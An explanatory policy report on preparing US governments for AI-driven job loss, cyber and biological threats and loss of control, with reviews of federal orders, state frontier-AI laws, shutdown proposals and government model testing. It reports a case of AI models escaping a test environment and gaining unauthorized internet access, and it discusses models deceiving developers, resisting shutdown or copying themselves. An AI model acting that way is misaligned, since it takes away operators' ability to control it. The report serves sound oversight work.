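# Preparing US state and federal governments for economic and security risks from advanced AI

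## What governments are preparing for and who is responsible

In public policy, advanced AI means software that can do many kinds of intellectual work at or near the level of a skilled person, including writing, programming, analysis, and long computer tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialized function. People in the field call the most capable of these at any given time "frontier models," and each law on the subject defines them in its own way.

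US state and federal governments face both economic and security risks from advanced AI. The economic risks are fast job loss, falling tax revenue and strain on the systems that pay benefits. The security risks are cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. The two kinds of risk mostly concern different officials, but one event can involve both. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, an AI-powered hack in late 2026 took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits, for days.

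The same article describes a test of how capable models had become by December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security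 Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

### The economic risks

Large-scale job loss from AI is still a forecast. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, from October 2026, reports both that warning and economists' observation that AI has not yet caused major displacement. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

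Sudden job loss raises government spending while reducing revenue. According to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), taxes on labor provide about two-thirds of federal revenue. The top tenth of earners supply roughly one-third of federal revenue through the income tax, and researchers expect AI to affect lawyers, analysts and software developers before lower-paid workers. RAND simulated a 10 percent shock to employment in four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new work and whether AI firms charge monopoly prices or compete on price. If workers find no new work and a few firms dominate, revenue from labor taxes falls by 1.5 percentage points of GDP, while revenue from business taxes rises by only 0.2. If competition makes AI cheap instead, prices fall across the economy, which reduces tax receipts but not the national debt. RAND presents the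 four scenarios as extremes of what could happen.

Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, says the concern about the tax base is likely overstated and advises policymakers against changing the tax base on the assumption that labor income will decline. Agrawal and Fox, in *The Smarter State?* (2026), do expect AI to move income from labor toward capital, but they see mostly familiar problems, like those e-commerce and remote work already posed for state and local taxes.

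A shock would affect states differently depending on how they raise money. Revenue follows the job and stock markets in states that rely mainly on personal income tax, and consumer spending in those that rely mainly on sales tax, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Tax Revenue Stabilizes but Budget Pressures Persist* (2026) explains. In California, stock pay at some of the state's largest technology companies supplied about 10 percent of income tax withholding in 2025, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *California's growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). A collapse in AI shares would cut that revenue, and so might an AI boom that eliminated well-paid jobs. Reserves would not cover a long slump in either case. The median state could run on its reserves for 47.8 days in 2025, down from 54.5 the year before, according to a Pew figure cited in Hardy's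 *States face more budget pressures amid rising costs, slow growth*.

### The security risks

Cyberattacks are the security risk with the most evidence behind them. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, so a government that learns of a new capability in a closed model may have only months to prepare before people can use a similar capability without safeguards.

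The evidence on biology comes from the laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. It is hard to assess how much the remaining obstacles, such as getting materials, would hold back someone who wanted a biological weapon, and Bengio and colleagues leave that question open.

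Loss of control has the fewest documented cases. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for severe cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The broader definition above requires only that operators cannot promptly stop the system, and OpenAI disclosed a case that meets it in July 2026. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorized internet access. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

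### Who holds which powers

American law divides responsibility for these risks between the states and the federal government, but not along the line between economic and security risks. Sanders (2026) points out in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that states are the primary regulators of public health, insurance, professional licensing and crime. They also run their own emergency management agencies and share authority with the federal government over workplace safety and consumer protection. The federal government runs the military and the intelligence agencies, controls exports of sensitive goods such as advanced chips, and collects the national labor statistics. Congress can also displace state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption.

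Unemployment insurance shows how much the state and federal governments depend on each other. The states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands run 53 separate programs under the oversight of the federal Labor Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). The states fund 85 to 90 percent of the spending in economic expansions. In recessions, Congress has added temporary federal benefits to the permanent programs, but these exist only when Congress creates them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). The federal government has no claims offices of its own, so it relies on the 53 programs' computers and staff to pay any benefits Congress approves.

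States depend on the federal government for money. Federal funds made up about 34.2 percent of the roughly $3.1 trillion that states collected in fiscal 2024, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal Share of State Budgets Continues Decline From Pandemic Highs* (2026). Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, accounted for 68.8 percent of federal grants, so a governor could not simply redirect most of this money to a new emergency. Nearly every state must also balance its budget, while the federal government can borrow during a downturn.

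The federal government is shifting some of the cost of the safety net to the states. States used to split the cost of administering federal food aid with Washington, but since October 2026 they have had to pay three-fourths of it, a change that WTOP News' *Trump's 'beautiful' new law means states have big decisions this year* (2026) described in advance. From late 2027, some states that make errors in more than 6 percent of payments will also have to cover part of the benefits. A sudden wave of applicants could raise such a state's staffing costs, and also its share of benefit costs if hurried staff made more mistakes.

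Knowledge about security risks is scarce, and much of it is held outside government. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the mandate to protect the country, but the companies know how the models work. Federal agencies also have expertise that the companies lack. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to assess nuclear risks from its models because the company could not judge those risks alone. States have little of either kind of expertise, yet their hospitals and health departments would probably see the first patients in a biological attack. A 2025 California law requires AI developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office.

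### A plan and a capability

Preparedness is the demonstrated ability to notice a threat, decide, respond and recover within a stated time. A written plan may contribute to that ability but does not demonstrate it. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*, from 2011, made national preparedness a shared responsibility of all levels of government, the private and nonprofit sectors and individual citizens. It listed cyberattacks and pandemics among the threats.

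Congress wrote the difference between a plan and a capability into law in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, an organization has a capability when it can perform particular tasks "under specific conditions and to specific performance standards". Planning is one part of a capability, along with organization, equipment, training and exercises. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to set clear and quantifiable measures for national preparedness plans.

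FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment* describes how states decide what to prepare for. A state identifies the threats that could affect it, works out the impact each would have, and then sets capability targets, which describe what it should be able to do in response. Guidance from Bay Area UASI, the San Francisco region's federally funded security program, breaks each target into a scale, a task and a time limit, which it calls the impact, objective and timeframe. Each year the state scores itself against its targets. The weakness is that the state does the scoring, and outsiders see its results only if it chooses to share them, because FEMA keeps them for official use.

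The goal "have an AI incident plan" shows what the method adds. A state can meet that goal with a document nobody has opened since its adoption. Suppose officials instead pick one threat, an AI-driven intrusion into the system that pays unemployment benefits, and estimate that 60,000 people a week would miss a payment. They could then write this target (the figures are only illustrative):

> Within 4 hours of the first sign of intrusion, on any day and without the software vendor's help, isolate the affected computers and alert the governor's office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 72 hours, pay 60,000 claimants by a backup route. Within 14 days, restore the claims system from clean copies.

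The target is written this way so that officials can tell whether the state has missed it. If staff in a drill pay only 45,000 of the 60,000 people by the deadline, officials can check whether equipment, staffing or training caused the shortfall of 15,000 payments.

The time limit should also be based on evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A state that aimed to detect an intruder within a day could meet that target and still lose control of its network. The run faced no human defenders, so its time is only a rough guide to the speed of a real attack, but it suggests that time limits set even two years ago need review.

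Economic targets can take the same form. One might be to make 90 percent of first payments within 21 days when new unemployment claims reach five times their normal level, and to sustain that for six months.

### Three capacities and a fourth

Targets like these test particular tasks. Egan and colleagues offer a broader, three-part list of what the federal government needs to be able to do.

Situational awareness is the ability to monitor what new models can do and understand what that means for the country. The authors would build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan to make testing and information sharing compulsory if voluntary efforts prove inadequate.

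Agile policymaking is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk materializes. Much of it is preparation, such as writing contingency plans for particular scenarios and maintaining a standing group of agencies whose staff already know one another. It partly addresses what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. If officials have drafted a measure in advance, they can wait longer for evidence with less risk.

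Incident response is the ability to contain the damage from an event. The authors recommend updated playbooks, regular exercises with companies, and a formal review after each incident, with the lessons used to improve the other two capacities.

Egan and colleagues had national security in mind, and the scheme fits it well but fits job loss less well. A cyberattack has a beginning, and responders can work toward an end. Layoffs spread over months, often with no attacker and no clear moment to declare an emergency, and they harm a household for as long as the income is missing. Even if a government measured the losses accurately and passed a relief law within a week, people would go unpaid if the benefit office could not verify their identities and send the money. Governments therefore need a fourth capacity for economic disruption, which is to support people who lose income, at scale and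 for as long as they need it, and to help them into new work where it exists. States run most of the systems needed for this, but much of the money for a long slump would have to come from the federal government.

### Four views of what government should do

People who agree on the risks still disagree on how far government should go. The view closest to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is that the country is safest if it leads in AI, and that government should rely mainly on voluntary commitments and existing law. Vice President JD Vance warned that same year that excessive restriction would paralyze a promising technology. Egan and colleagues want more government capacity without heavy regulation. They doubt that voluntary promises will last as keeping them grows more expensive, and note that Google took more than a month after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a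 full safety evaluation, but they also blame Europe's accumulated rules for weakening its AI industry. Advocates of enforceable standards reply that detecting a danger is of little use if government can't act on it, so officials need the legal power to stop a model. Sanders partly agrees, arguing that the public will not trust AI until someone can hold developers to account, and that states are best placed to do it. Others worry most about government itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralization and raises the danger that governments will use these tools for "tyranny and conquest". Someone who puts that danger first would want firm limits and an expiry date on any emergency power over AI before officials receive it.

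## What laws, orders and plans commit governments to do

Laws, executive orders and signed pledges are evidence of the capacity a government intends to have, but they differ in force. A statute can oblige a company to report an incident and let a court fine it if it doesn't. An executive order directs the agencies under a president or governor, and a successor can revoke it. A voluntary pledge works only if those who signed it choose to keep it. By late 2026 the federal government was relying mainly on orders and pledges to deal with frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois had passed statutes.

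### Federal plans and orders

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers security incidents and jobs. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams. It also calls for CISA to revise its cyber playbooks so that agencies' security officers consult their AI officials. The plan calls for the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to analyze the labor market and plan for different scenarios, and to use discretionary funds to quickly retrain workers displaced by AI.

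The plan recommends all of these actions but sets no deadlines or dollar amounts. It does not specify how many incidents the response teams should be able to handle at once, or how many displaced workers the retraining money should reach. The format that emergency managers use for capability targets includes an impact, an objective and a timeframe, and the plan gives only objectives.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, and agencies are to develop classified benchmarks to measure what models can do. The order creates no licensing system, and a company that takes part needs no federal approval to release its model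 afterward.

The same order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the group would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share these flaws and coordinate responses. Early warnings are useful because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones at hacking. But hospitals and state benefits agencies still have to install the fixes themselves, and many run old software that they cannot easily take offline.

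On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence," or SI, for what most people call AI, and federal documents since then have used the new term. One of the first was NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which came out in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, from building technical controls to notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. This definition is much broader than the one in California law because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

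### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he changed the vocabulary, Trump met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force*. Six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding." It commits them to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring set out:

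- controls that monitor models in training and in use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they do not
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports

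The design resembles how public companies check their accounts, and if companies follow it, a failure at one layer could be caught at the next. It is weak as a tool of government because the findings go to the company's own board. The Accord does not support writing these commitments into law right away, saying only that this may make sense "over time." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that announced an audit and then skipped it, but only after the fact. President Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023, with much less powerful models in mind.

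The Accord could also create a legal problem for its signatories. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring points out that competitors who do so may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then to finish its work, according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the work is due around February 12, 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other three leaders each run a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael of the Defense Department runs the committee on reporting and response, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel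 Management runs the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC runs the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a separate group on carrying out the Accord.

The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability." Job loss is not one of them, and no committee covers it. Clayton said that the Labor Department would handle workforce and economic effects. That division of work may be sensible, but it means the most senior federal body on AI is organized around security, and nobody on it is assigned to check whether states could pay benefits after a sudden wave of layoffs.

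Michael's committee may matter most for preparedness. The White House wants it to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues." A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) reports that the leaders did warn companies against delayed notification.

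Democrats in Congress have questioned how much the group can do. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, or whether it included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorized the group. The lack of authorization affects both how long the group lasts and what it can order. CNA reports that the task force set itself up for 120 days. It can write a reporting protocol in that time, but a permanent agency would need to receive the reports after it ends.

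The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was still considering in late October 2026, contains many of the same principles as the Accord, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Unlike the Accord, a statute would bind companies that had not signed anything, and it would still bind the signatories if keeping their promise became expensive.

### The state laws on frontier developers

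California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the state statutes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The act mainly requires disclosure. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how they handle the most serious risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which gives officials some information about systems that have not been released to the public. The act also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

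New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The two laws differ most in how quickly a company must report and to whom.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the fullest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds |
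| What is reportable | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Incidents defined largely as in California |
| Notification window | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
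| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 and the other two states' laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring safety audits, as Crowell & Moring note.

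How much a state learns about AI incidents depends on which ones developers must report. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test, enters another company's network and does $20 million of damage, one-fiftieth of the dollar threshold, without hurting anyone. The developer would not have to tell California unless the agent had also deceived it in a way that revealed a much greater danger. The same event would clearly be a control incident under the federal practices, but those are voluntary.

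CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the events of 2026 exposed this gap, and that advocates of regulation want a lower threshold. There is a reason to keep it high, since an office notified of every odd thing an AI agent did in testing would need a large technical staff to find the few reports that mattered. But a threshold set at death or disaster mostly excludes near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn that a safeguard does not work. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for that reason.

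The reporting deadline matters as much as the definition. An attacker who kept up GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace in the Zero Energy test could get through three such networks in 48 hours and 23 in 15 days. A state that learns of an incident on the fifteenth day can still investigate and revise its rules, but it is too late to warn its hospitals and utilities. New York's 72-hour deadline is closer to what a responder could use. California also has a 24-hour rule, but it applies only when someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger, so an intrusion into a payment system might not qualify.

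Industry was divided over SB 53. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would make developers spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Anthropic endorsed it, saying it wrote into law what many companies already did and kept competitors from gaining an edge by disclosing less. AEI, a generally pro-market think tank, also defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. The events of 2026 weakened the objection that the risks were hypothetical. They also gave some support to AEI's argument, since California's definition of an incident was out of date within months of taking effect. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year,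 according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

### Who checks the developers

Disclosure is of limited use if nobody outside the company can check whether it is true. To address this, California's SB 813 creates a framework for the state to approve independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that examine AI systems for safety risks. The bill became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and standards for AI auditors.

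Neither law put an approved verifier inside a laboratory right away. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18 to speed up implementation of both laws, gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organizations. The order sets a deadline of December 1, 2027, for starting the auditor program. Newsom leaves office in January, so both dates fall under his successor, Xavier Becerra.

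The same order called for the agency's advice by November 16 on four possible changes to the law: placing verifiers inside AI laboratories, having them check the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report loss-of-control incidents. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory safety standards and licensed verifiers who would test models throughout development and give state regulators their unredacted findings. It also recommends expanding what companies must report and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

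Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. To protect auditors' independence, the panel behind the report's recommendations suggests that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence, CalMatters reports. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. The White House Accord also includes an external auditor but does not solve the problem of independence.

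Virginia has put more weight on the state's own response. The Virginia Governor's Office's *Executive Order 22* (2026) creates a rapid-response AI task force and a supporting policy planning unit. Its reasons include job displacement, biological weapons, espionage and models escaping control. Few of these texts cover economic and security risks together. California, for instance, addressed the workforce in a separate order in May (California Governor's Office, 2026), and its November report covers only catastrophic risk.

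Governor Abigail Spanberger then signed Executive Directive 6, which covers the state's own computers rather than AI companies. It requires Virginia's secretary of public safety to set up a Cyber Consortium, which must adopt two plans, one for preventing and responding to cyberattacks across the state and one for hardening infrastructure. It also requires the AI task force to send an independent team to look for weaknesses in connected state data systems, according to Potomac Local. Of these requirements, the team's review comes closest to testing a capability, because it will examine the systems as they are.

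### California's emergency shutdown proposal

The most disputed recommendation in California's report would let state officials order a company to halt a dangerous AI model. The idea goes back to SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The new proposal would keep that requirement and add the state's power to order a shutdown.

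The company would be first responsible for containing a model that goes wrong. It and the cloud companies whose computers it rents would prepare for a shutdown. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* lists the steps as stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test the procedure periodically, in part to make sure a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

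The state would step in if the company could not or would not act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If agents were attacking outside networks, for example, officials might cut off the agents' internet access and leave the model available for other work. The order would take effect at once. The company could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, draw lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

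Shortly before the report came out, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a case for limiting emergency powers over AI. It argues that many state emergency laws define a disaster as almost any man-made event that threatens life or property, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. It therefore argues that legislators should set limits before a crisis. With COVID-19, limits came only after governors had used the powers. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

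Cato wants an emergency declaration to require an objective trigger, such as a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period (Cato suggests 14 days). It would also have a fixed expiry date, and each renewal would require fresh evidence. Cato also wants a list of which emergency tools apply to AI, excluding the most sweeping ones. A governor could still act in the first hours.

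California's proposal limits scope well, because it only gives officials the power to stop a model. The least-restrictive rule narrows that power further, so officials could not use it to seize property or restrict movement. The trigger is only partly adequate. Courts can apply the words "imminent" and "catastrophic", and compelling evidence is a demanding standard, whereas a standard of credible evidence would let officials act on a single plausible warning. But "a serious risk of loss of human control" is a judgment on which experts disagree. The legislature could meet Cato's test by requiring, before any order, a finding from a licensed verifier that does not work for the company concerned.

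The sharpest difference is over how an order ends. In California's version, it ends when the danger has passed, and the officials who issued it decide when that is unless a court intervenes. Cato would have it lapse after 14 days unless the legislature votes to continue it. A legislative vote suits a statewide emergency better than an order against one company's model, which depends on whether particular evidence meets a legal standard. Judges are better at deciding that. A vote within 14 days could also be hard to arrange. California's legislators were away from Sacramento for most of the autumn of 2026, so an order issued in October would have lapsed unless the governor had called them back. Having orders expire on a set date unless a judge renews them on fresh evidence would address most of Cato's concern without depending on when the legislature meets.

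These measures don't help with models that are beyond the developer's reach. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that it is hard to disable a model running on independent outside servers. A shutdown order works best against a closed model on a few known cloud platforms. It doesn't work against an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the state would have to rely on defending its own systems.

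California cannot use the power yet because the recommendations need legislation. Lawmakers could begin to introduce it on December 7, and Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law."

### Federal attempts to displace state law

The Trump administration prefers a single national policy. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to discourage states from regulating AI. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. The order instead told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that have them, and White House advisers to draft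 a preemption bill for Congress.

The table above shows the case for one national rule. A developer with an incident to report would have a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another, with different offices to notify. Some technology companies opposed SB 53, arguing that AI legislation belongs at the federal level. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, agrees that the country could use a national standard and has offered his law as the model. But he objects to a federal government that declines to regulate and tells the states not to either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, companies would have no specific legal duty to report frontier-model incidents, and the government would depend on whatever voluntary system the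 Super Intelligence Force devises.

So far the order has not displaced any of the three frontier statutes. SB 53 took effect on schedule and remains in force, and states have kept adding to the AI laws that the order was meant to reduce. The Justice Department announced its task force on January 9, 2026. In October it folded that task force's work into a larger one, which coordinates all the department's civil and criminal work on AI, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes. The new group's duties include coordinating the department's own AI lawsuits, so the department could still sue. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, a state that builds an office around its reporting law risks losing the law.

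### Money, staff and practice

Legal texts give little indication of whether anyone can carry them out. Virginia's Directive 6 requires two statewide plans and a security review but specifies no spending amount or completion date. The governor would have complied with her directive whether the review went to 15 specialists with a spring deadline, who could find and fix serious vulnerabilities, or to two people borrowed from other work, who could take years.

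Under SB 53, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's full duties, would pay at most 0.2 percent of that revenue for one violation, and the largest developers would pay a far smaller share. The Attorney General must also learn of a violation before seeking a fine, which is hard when the violation is a failure to report. The law's whistleblower protections may therefore do more to enforce it than its fines do.

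It takes longest to see how a law works in practice. A month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it. Under the law, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether anyone there reads them at night, understands what an AI company is describing, or knows which hospital or utility to call. Starting in 2027, the office will publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and remove identifying details. This protects companies that report honestly but makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the state did with any one report.

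## Government testing of AI models

California's proposed shutdown power would require compelling evidence that a model is dangerous. Much of that evidence would come from evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. AISI runs evaluations for the British government and CAISI for the American government, but neither can force a company to act on the results.

### How an evaluation works

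Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but a government that wants advance warning needs access before release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, about a week before OpenAI launched it.

The testers then choose a task. AISI used to adapt puzzles from public hacking contests, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and took little account of how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through. It still uses short tasks too, including a set of 95 in four levels of difficulty (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Short tasks make it easy to compare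 models, while a range tests whether a model can combine many skills over a long job.

How capable a model appears can depend on which task testers choose. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in mid-2026 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company. The same model later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hardened network.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They remove the safeguards that make it refuse, give it suitable tools and instructions, and allow it enough time to work. If they do any of this badly, the model scores too low because it fails at tasks it could have done.

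A test can greatly understate a model's abilities if it limits the model to too few tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half of the 12 successes would have counted as failures, and the model would have scored 50 percent or less instead of 100 percent. Officials might then have concluded that the network was reasonably safe, even though an attacker willing to spend a little more would have succeeded. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year with a budget of 100 million tokens, the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

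If a test is sound, a model's success is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a network can do so under those conditions, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools, more time or human help. This is why AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

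Scoring requires a comparison, usually with a human or an earlier model. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The number of attempts also matters, because a model's performance varies from run to run. The newer of two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so the gap may be due to chance. NIST has published statistical methods for measuring this uncertainty and demonstrated them on 22 frontier models.

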